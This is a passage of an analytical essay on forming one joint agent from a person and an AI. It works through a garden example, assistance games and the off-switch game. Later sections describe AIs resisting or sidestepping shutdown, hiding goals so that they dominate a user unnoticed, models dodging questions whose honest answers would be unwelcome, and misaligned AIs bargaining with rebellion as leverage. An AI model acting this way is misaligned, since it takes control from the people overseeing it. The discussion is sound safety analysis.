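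Much of the AI systems' advantage comes from how much they can read. Preseen's system consulted Ethiopian election results in Amharic for one question and followed Vatican newsletters for another. The forecaster estimates that a language model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He also finds that the systems are sometimes overconfident and sometimes misapply probability or miss connections that other forecasters would make.

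AI systems' lead in forecasting is clearest for questions about whether an event will happen by a given date. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* distinguishes these from conditional questions, such as how an election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional questions about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse on them. Experts there thought the systems were still worse than top human forecasters, but wouldn't guess how they compared with a person of average intelligence. Causal questions are harder still, because answering them requires predicting what an event would cause, not just what tends to accompany it.

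Before a joint agent acts, it must compare what several actions would cause, though it will take only one of them. But its running weights depend only on the members' predictions of what it observes after the actions it takes. An AI member could therefore gain weight by predicting news events well, even if it is worse than the other member at judging what each action would cause.

These contests also leave much of a human member's knowledge untested. Forecasting platforms choose questions of public interest that forecasters can research and that public evidence can later settle. They don't ask what a particular person will do next, which that person, knowing their own intentions, may predict better than any AI.

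### Sharing control of a cursor

Some systems already combine a person's private knowledge of their goal with software's prediction of it. A brain–computer interface converts electrical signals from the brain into commands for a cursor or robotic arm. If the electrodes sit on the scalp, the signals are noisy and the commands are often wrong. In *shared control*, also called shared autonomy, software guesses what the user is trying to do and helps complete the movement.

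Suppose Alice wants to move a cursor to one of two targets, and each reading of her brain signals has a 70% chance of giving the correct direction. If both targets are equally likely at first and the errors are independent, one reading of "left" makes the left target 70% likely, and three in a row make it 93% likely. If the software also uses the surroundings, and they make the left target three times as likely as the right one before any reading, a single "left" raises its probability to 87.5%.

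A simple way to share control is to average two commands:

$$\text{movement} = (1-c)\times\text{decoded command} + c\times\text{software's command}.$$

The decoded command is the direction read from Alice's brain signals. The software's command points towards its best guess at her goal, and $c$ rises with its confidence in that guess. *Semi-Autonomous Continuous Robotic Arm Control Using an Augmented Reality Brain-Computer Interface* tested a system that adjusts its assistance this way. Eighteen people used it to reach for targets in three dimensions, and their success rate was 36.1% higher than with direct control.

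*Brain–computer interface control with artificial intelligence copilots* (*Nature Machine Intelligence*, 2025) applied shared control to brain signals recorded from the scalp. The system combines the decoded signals with the user's inferred intention and information about the surroundings, team member Sangjoon Lee explains in the University of Illinois' *AI-Powered Co-pilot Offers New Autonomy for People with Paralysis*. Four people, one of them paralysed, used it to move a cursor and to pick up and place blocks with a robotic arm (UCLA Samueli, *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent*, 2025).

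With the copilot, the paralysed participant hit targets at 3.9 times the previous rate, according to the study's abstract, which Lee reproduces in *Brain-AI System Translates Thoughts Into Movement*. This is a large gain, but it comes from one person. The tasks also suit a copilot, because guessing the goal is much easier when it must be one of a few visible targets or blocks.

Calculating Alice's likely goal resembles calculating running weights. We can treat "Alice wants the left target" and "Alice wants the right target" as two members and multiply the odds between them after every reading. But Alice's goal is real, unlike the result of Critch's imaginary coin, so the software's probability can be right or wrong. The system weighs beliefs about her goal and serves only her values.

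If the software gives a goal zero probability, no brain signal can make it consider that goal, just as a member who rules out a green cake loses all weight when one appears. Averaging movements can also go wrong, even when both commands are sensible. If Alice steers left of an obstacle and the software steers right, the averaged movement may hit it.

### Does the pair beat the better member?

People and AI systems that work together usually combine judgments rather than movements. An AI system might suggest a diagnosis or a price, and a person then makes the final decision. According to MIT Sloan, Michelle Vaccaro and two colleagues (2024) analysed 370 results from 106 experiments of this general kind, comparing each pair with whichever member did better alone.

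The abstract of *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, posted on The Living Library, reports that pairs of a person and an AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39). Pairs fell short of their better member when they made decisions and did significantly better when they created content. They outperformed their better member when that member was the person, but did worse when it was the AI.

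One plausible explanation is that people who are better than the AI at a task can also tell when it is wrong, while people who are worse may overrule good advice. If so, these losses should become more common as AI systems improve, unless people change how they use them. The experiments date from 2024 or earlier, so they don't measure how people work with current systems.

*Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyses the same set of studies and emphasises giving people a chance to learn. It also notes that pairs reliably outperform both members when each member makes a judgment independently and a statistical formula then combines the two. The formula weights the judgments, so the person doesn't have to decide when to defer.

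Such a formula can benefit from the worse member. Suppose Alice and Bob estimate the weights of many cakes. Their errors are independent and average zero, but Alice's average squared error is 1 and Bob's is 4. If we give her estimates a weight of 0.8 and his 0.2, the combined average squared error is

$$0.8^2\times 1 + 0.2^2\times 4 = 0.8,$$

which is better than Alice's own. Running weights would lose this benefit, because over many cakes Bob's weight would approach zero. The policy theorem avoids this problem by assuming that the members have already learned all they can from each other, but pairs in practice often haven't.

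People also differ in how well they work with AI. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann analysed data from 667 people and found significant synergy overall. They also found that the ability to work with an AI was distinct from the ability to solve problems alone. People who were better at understanding others' perspectives did better with an AI but not on their own. A person's record of predictions made alone may therefore be a poor guide to how much they add to a pair.

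The table compares what these arrangements weigh with what Critch and Russell's robot weighs.

| Arrangement | What it weighs | Whose values it serves |
|---|---|---|
| Brain–computer interface with a copilot | the decoded command and beliefs about the user's goal | the user's |
| Person with an AI adviser | the person's prediction and the AI's | the person's |
| Statistical formula | the person's prediction and the AI's | those of whoever uses the result |
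| Critch and Russell's robot | both members' utilities, with weights that depend on their predictions | both members' |

Critch and Russell's robot is the only arrangement designed to give weight to an AI member's utility function. An AI's preferences might still affect the other arrangements. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, for example, the models avoided questions whose honest answers would be unwelcome. If an adviser avoided its user's questions in this way, it would change what the user believed before making a decision. But Wang and colleagues measured which questions the models chose, not how honestly they answered the questions they were given.

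## What follows for a person and an AI acting as one?

Suppose now that Alice is a person and the other member is an AI system. They share a garden, which a robot plants every May. The robot can plant only vegetables, only flowers, or half of each. Alice values these options at 30, 0 and 20. Training gave the AI a utility function that favours flowers, so it values them at 0, 30 and 20. People and current AI systems fit the theorems' assumptions only roughly, but suppose Alice and the AI both have coherent beliefs and values. What the theorems imply then depends on whether the two differ in beliefs, values or both.

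### If they share values

Suppose first that training went better and the AI has the same utility function as Alice. They can still disagree about the weather. Covering the tomato seedlings tonight would reduce utility by 10 units, and losing them to frost would reduce it by 50, so covering them is worthwhile if the chance of frost is above 20%. Alice thinks the chance is 10%, and the AI thinks it is 60%.

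Like any two members who share values, the person and the AI can compromise on a linear pool of their forecasts. The joint agent will cover the seedlings if the AI's forecast gets more than a fifth of the weight. The pair still has to decide whose predictions to use, but that depends on who knows more about frost, not on whose interests matter.

Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024), in *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, study a person and an AI that have the same payoffs but different information. If one of them knows everything the other knows, the pair loses nothing by letting that one decide alone. When each knows something the other doesn't, the best policy may be to divide the decisions between them. In one example, the person knows which version of an operating system is running, and the AI knows which version a piece of code will work on. If the AI always asks before running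 the code, the person has to answer without knowing which version it works on. The pair does better when the AI runs code for one version without asking and asks only about code for the other. If the AI could tell the person everything it had observed, she could make every decision herself and the pair would lose nothing.

Running weights are harmless to Alice in this case. The AI's forecasts might soon get almost all the weight, but both weights multiply the same utility function, so her values keep all their influence. This is only true if the two utility functions match on everything the joint agent might do. An AI that wants the tomatoes to survive as much as Alice does, but cares less about her water bill, doesn't share her values in the sense the theorem requires.

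### If they share beliefs

If the AI again prefers flowers, and Alice has checked its forecasts for years and come to accept all of them, Harsanyi's theorem applies. The joint agent then maximises a weighted sum of the two utility functions, with fixed weights. If the weights are equal, it plants equal amounts of each.

The AI could predict every frost for fifty years without gaining priority over Alice, because she makes the same predictions. Better forecasts still help them both, because the robot makes fewer mistakes.

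Skill at forecasting could affect the weights when the two first set them. If the AI can withhold its forecasts and Alice would do badly without them, she has more to gain from a deal than the AI does, and Nash's solution favours the member with less to gain. The AI might therefore start with a larger weight, but that weight would not grow afterwards.

### From better prediction to less influence

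When a person and an AI differ in both beliefs and values, the joint agent can copy one of them. It can also merge their beliefs and values, but it will then sometimes reject an option that both of them prefer. Or it can follow the policy theorem and let weight shift over time toward whichever of them predicts better.

Copying Alice seems less objectionable here than it did when the other member was Bob. She would be a dictator in the technical sense, but most people would say that she is using software she controls. The drift is more worrying, because it supports the following argument:

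1. The AI's utility function has a positive starting weight.
2. Alice and the AI still have different beliefs after hearing each other out.
3. They commit themselves to a policy that is Pareto-optimal by their own priors.
4. The AI's predictions of what the robot observes stay closer to the truth than Alice's, by a margin that doesn't shrink to nothing.
5. The arrangement lasts for many observations, and neither of them can leave it.

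So Alice's running weight will almost certainly approach zero, however large it was at the start. If she and the AI start with equal weights, and the AI's advantage matches that of the better forecaster in the series of cakes, her weight will be about 1% after 50 observations, and the robot will have stopped planting vegetables long before then.

The mathematics is sound, so Alice can avoid the conclusion only by rejecting a premise. An obvious candidate is the premise that she and the AI keep disagreeing, because anyone who believes that the AI predicts better has a reason to listen to it. Once Alice has fully updated on the AI's forecast, she can't consistently expect it to score better than her own, because whatever probability she holds is the one she expects to score best.

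Even partial updating protects Alice. If Bob had moved from 60% to 75% in the series of cakes, he would have fallen behind by a factor of about 1.4 instead of 97. Alice therefore risks losing influence only on questions where she thinks the AI is wrong.

Accepting everything the AI reports is also risky. An AI that favours flowers could gain by convincing her that vegetables will fail this year. She can check its frost forecasts against a long record, but she may have no such record for its claims about the soil. If she believes a false claim about the soil, she gets flowers even though her values still carry the same weight in the joint decision.

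She could also decline to commit to a Pareto-optimal policy, since her agreement with the AI would be a case of spurious unanimity. She could instead insist on a minimum weight or a right to withdraw, though by her own prior she would expect a somewhat worse outcome. Critch and Russell's theorem applies to members who hand over control completely. People who use AI systems today rarely do that, and the theorem doesn't imply that they should.

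The premise about prediction could fail too, if what the robot observes consists mostly of Alice's own choices and not of the weather.

Even if she accepts all five premises, she has no reason to conclude that flowers are a better use of the garden. If we swapped the two utility functions, so that hers favoured flowers and the AI's favoured vegetables, the same forecasts would shift the same amount of weight towards vegetables. An argument that the AI has better values would need a further premise that the theorem doesn't supply, such as that whoever understands the world better also better understands what is worth wanting.

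### The AI's forecasts with the person's values

The argument also fails if the AI's utility function has no weight to begin with. The joint agent can use the AI's probabilities and Alice's utilities, and maximise

$$E_{AI}[U_A].$$

This agent is coherent because it has one probability function and one utility function and can update by Bayes' rule. In Mongin's terms, the AI is a probability dictator and Alice is a utility dictator. Neither is an overall dictator, so the joint agent must violate weak Pareto by his theorem.

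Alice and the AI can make a bet in the garden like the one on the cake's colour. Alice is 90% sure that April will be dry, and the AI is 90% sure that it will be wet. The robot could plant vegetables after a dry April and flowers after a wet one. Even if neither member cares about the weather itself, each values this plan at 27 and an even split of the garden at 20. But the joint agent uses the AI's probabilities and Alice's utilities, so it values the plan at only 0.1 × 30 = 3 and prefers the split. If it can choose freely, it plants only vegetables.

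This is not a defect if the AI's preferences deserve no weight. In that case, the AI's support for the plan is no reason to adopt it, and the two members' agreement counts for no more than Alice's preference alone. Her preference depends on a forecast that the joint agent considers wrong.

But the joint agent has still overruled Alice. If only her preferences count, the Pareto condition requires the joint agent to prefer whatever she prefers, which means using her beliefs as well. Excluding the AI's values therefore doesn't justify using its probabilities. Using them needs a separate reason, and the best one is that Alice wants the joint agent to do so. On a night when she would have left the seedlings uncovered, she may be glad that it went by the 60%. If she never agreed to this, she can complain that the joint agent took away her right to make her own mistakes.

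One could instead change what the Pareto condition refers to. *Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem and what it means for CEV* applies the theorem to an AI that serves everyone. (CEV, or coherent extrapolated volition, is a proposal that such an AI should do what people would want if they knew more and had thought longer.) In the comments, the post's author suggests that the condition could cover what people would prefer if they knew the probabilities as well as the AI did. The joint agent in the garden meets this condition automatically, because Alice would rank every option as the joint agent does if she had the AI's probabilities.

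Someone replying to that comment doubted that the matter is so simple and asked whether people have common priors. That seems to be the right question. If the AI's 60% comes from weather data that Alice hasn't seen, she would want to use it. But if they have seen the same data and started from different priors, she needs another reason to think the AI's probability is more accurate, such as its record on similar nights.

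### Assistance games

Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) formalised this division of labour in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. A person and a robot act in the same environment and both receive the person's reward, but only she knows the reward function. The robot starts with a prior over the possible reward functions and learns from what she does. She knows the robot's prior. Researchers now usually call this an *assistance game*.

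The robot has beliefs but no separate values. If it learns that Alice wants coffee in the morning, it should make her some, not want coffee itself. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues contrast this with employment, where the employee has their own desires. They argue that misalignment in AI comes entirely from unequal information, because designers who could describe the correct reward function could program it in. An assistance game is therefore always a case of shared values. The robot has no utility function of its own that could gain weight when it predicts well.

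Because the person and the robot both gain when the robot learns what she values, she has a reason to teach it. In one example, she makes two items, each a staple or a paperclip, and the robot then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. A staple is worth 0.51 to her and a paperclip 0.49. If she considers only her own items, she makes two staples, worth 1.02. But the robot will then infer that she strongly prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, she loses 0.02 on her own items, but the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50.

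*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell et al., 2016) examines when such a robot would let a person stop it. Suppose the robot is about to pull up a plant. It thinks there is a 60% chance that this is worth 10 to Alice and a 40% chance that it is worth −10. Doing nothing is worth 0. If the robot acts at once, the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it waits for Alice's decision and she always decides correctly, it pulls up the plant only when she wants that, so the expected utility is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The robot therefore has a reason to wait and no reason to disable its off switch.

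Whether the robot should wait for her decision depends on how far it trusts her judgement. If she makes the wrong decision with probability $e$, waiting is worth $6 - 10e$, so the robot should act without her once $e$ is above 0.4. If it is 95% sure that she would want the plant gone, it should stop waiting for her when her error rate passes 5%. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't give the toddler an off switch.

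Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) prove in *Should Robots be Obedient?* that if a person sometimes gives orders that don't serve her own preferences, a robot that correctly infers those preferences does better on average than one that always obeys. As the robot learns, it comes to follow her orders only when they serve those preferences. A joint agent with the AI's beliefs and the person's values should do the same, but then Alice loses control over her garden even though the joint agent gives all the weight to her utility function.

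A robot can also be too sure of what a person wants before it has learned much. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a person and a robot who each add one block to a stack of two. The person wants both new blocks at the side, but the robot is more than two-thirds sure that she wants one at the side and one on top. If she puts her block at the side, this fits either goal, so the robot still puts its own on top. If she puts hers on top, the robot puts its own at the side, so she gets the wrong shape either way.

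Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot assume she chose her move to be understood. Someone who wanted one block in each place would have put hers on top to avoid confusion, so a block at the side shows that she wants both there. They prove that this assumption settles the robot's uncertainty in one step in a class of games where the person loses nothing by signaling this way.

Most early assistance games had about ten possible goals or fewer. *AssistanceZero* (2025) extends the method to an environment with about 10^400 possible goals, so the number of goals alone no longer limits it to toy problems. A more basic objection is that the person may not have a utility function to discover. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that uncertainty about which utility function someone has is different from uncertainty about whether she has one. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency*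 (2026) adds that a mandate is more than an inferred preference. The robot may correctly infer that Alice would like the old apple tree gone, but she hasn't asked anyone to cut it down.

### Shared AI systems

Critch and Russell also have in mind AI systems that serve people and have no stake of their own. In their examples, the members are people, companies or countries, and the AI is the joint agent. A family might share a team of household robots instead of owning one robot each, and companies or countries might share an online security system. Critch and Russell expect people to choose shared systems only if sharing is attractive enough, and a Pareto-optimal policy makes it more attractive to members who disagree about the facts.

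The races between nations that Critch hoped to prevent would also leave each country less time to make sure its own system was safe and had the right values.

In these arrangements, priority drifts from one person or country to another, and none of it goes to the AI. AI could still affect who gains priority. If one country relies on a better forecasting system than its partner and keeps the forecasts to itself, it will gain priority as the evidence comes in. Critch and Russell also warn that making a system serve even one person's values is very difficult. A system that serves two countries has to solve that problem for both.

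### If the AI's real aims are different

Assistance games protect Alice's values only if the AI maximises the reward function that its designers intended. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers an AI whose programmers have made a mistake, such as reversing a sign in the reward function. The AI still treats the person's instructions as information about her preferences, but it puts that information into the wrong formula. In some cases, no instruction she could give would change what it does. Even telling it to shut down would fail, because the AI would treat this as just more evidence about her preferences.

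More learning doesn't correct such an error, because the AI learns the value of a parameter but doesn't revise the formula that contains it. Carey finds that a shutdown command works better if the AI has to obey it regardless of its beliefs. Even then, an AI that foresees the command may avoid situations where the person can give it.

The error can be smaller than a reversed sign. Milli and colleagues find that a robot obeys too little if its model leaves out something the person cares about, while a robot whose model includes irrelevant features obeys more. They warn that the benefit of a robot's autonomy can easily turn into a loss from its disobedience, and recommend that designers err on the side of obedience for now.

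In the garden, Alice might believe that the joint agent maximises $E_{AI}[U_A]$ when it maximises $E_{AI}[U_{AI}]$. The AI would then be an overall dictator, although nobody had agreed to give its utility function any weight. She might not notice for a long time, because an AI that likes both tomatoes and flowers would cover the seedlings just as she wanted. The difference would appear only when tomatoes and flowers competed for space. Better forecasts would then only make the AI more effective at getting flowers.

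### Should an AI's preferences count?

The case so far for leaving out the AI's utility function assumes that no one is obliged to consider its preferences. Some people reject this assumption on moral grounds. If an AI system can be harmed or benefit, its interests may matter for the same reason Bob's do, and a joint agent that ignored them would wrong it. It is an open question whether any current system can be harmed or benefit in this way.

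A moral claim of this kind would support giving the AI's interests some weight that didn't depend on its record, but it wouldn't justify running weights. The claim would be about the AI's welfare, which its choices may not measure, and welfare doesn't matter more in a being that predicts frost well.

Other writers argue for giving weight to AI preferences because doing so could make cooperation possible. *Making deals with early schemers*, published in June 2025 by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, discusses AI systems that have the wrong goals but little chance of seizing power. Such a system might accept payment to help people guard against more dangerous successors. Peter Salib, a law professor, explains the reasoning for such deals in Transformer's *Making deals with AI sounds crazy. Is it?*: "If you have no cooperative options, it just leaves the uncooperative one."

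In bargaining terms, rebellion is the AI's outside option. Suppose the AI gives itself a 10% chance of gaining control of all the world's resources and expects nothing if it fails. If its utility is proportional to what it controls, it will want more than 10% of those resources in return for cooperating. If it also thinks people are only 50% likely to keep their promise, it will want them to promise more than 20%. This is why Redwood Research expects people would have to offer more generous terms to an AI that doubts them.

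Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026) suggests training AI systems to be risk-averse about resources, so that they would accept a smaller share in such deals. Such an AI would take $40 for certain over an even chance of $100 or nothing. If its utility were the square root of the resources it controlled, the share needed to secure its cooperation in the previous example would fall from 10% to 1%, or from 20% to 4% if it doubted the promise. But an AI with a 90% chance of success would still want more than 81%, even if it trusted people completely.

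Making promises believable may be harder than agreeing on a price. Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* notes that people control much of what an AI system can know, so the system can't easily check what they tell it. Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* seeks rules that would let models trust a company's honest offers. Nardo's *Proposal for making credible commitments to AIs* describes deals in which an AI works safely for a fixed term, such as 2026 to 2028, and people pay it later if they can verify that it complied. *A taxonomy of barriers to trading with early misaligned AIs* would prioritize deals that both sides can complete and verify soon, so that less depends on promises about the distant future.

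These proposals assume that an AI system's goals are stable enough for payment to change what it does, but Transformer reports that researchers disagree about how coherent those goals are. The proposals also base payment on the AI's ability to rebel rather than on its moral claim. A powerful AI could therefore demand a great deal even if it had no moral claim, and an AI with a strong claim would have nothing to bargain with if it had no chance of rebelling.

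A deal doesn't have to give the AI's utilities an ongoing weight in the joint agent's decisions. Alice could promise the AI one flower bed and let the joint agent use only her utilities for the rest of the garden. The AI would then have a reason to cooperate, and its share wouldn't grow each time it predicted the weather correctly. Judging by their own priors, both might prefer to add a bet on a dry April, but Alice would then risk losing part of her vegetable garden if the AI turned out to be the better forecaster.
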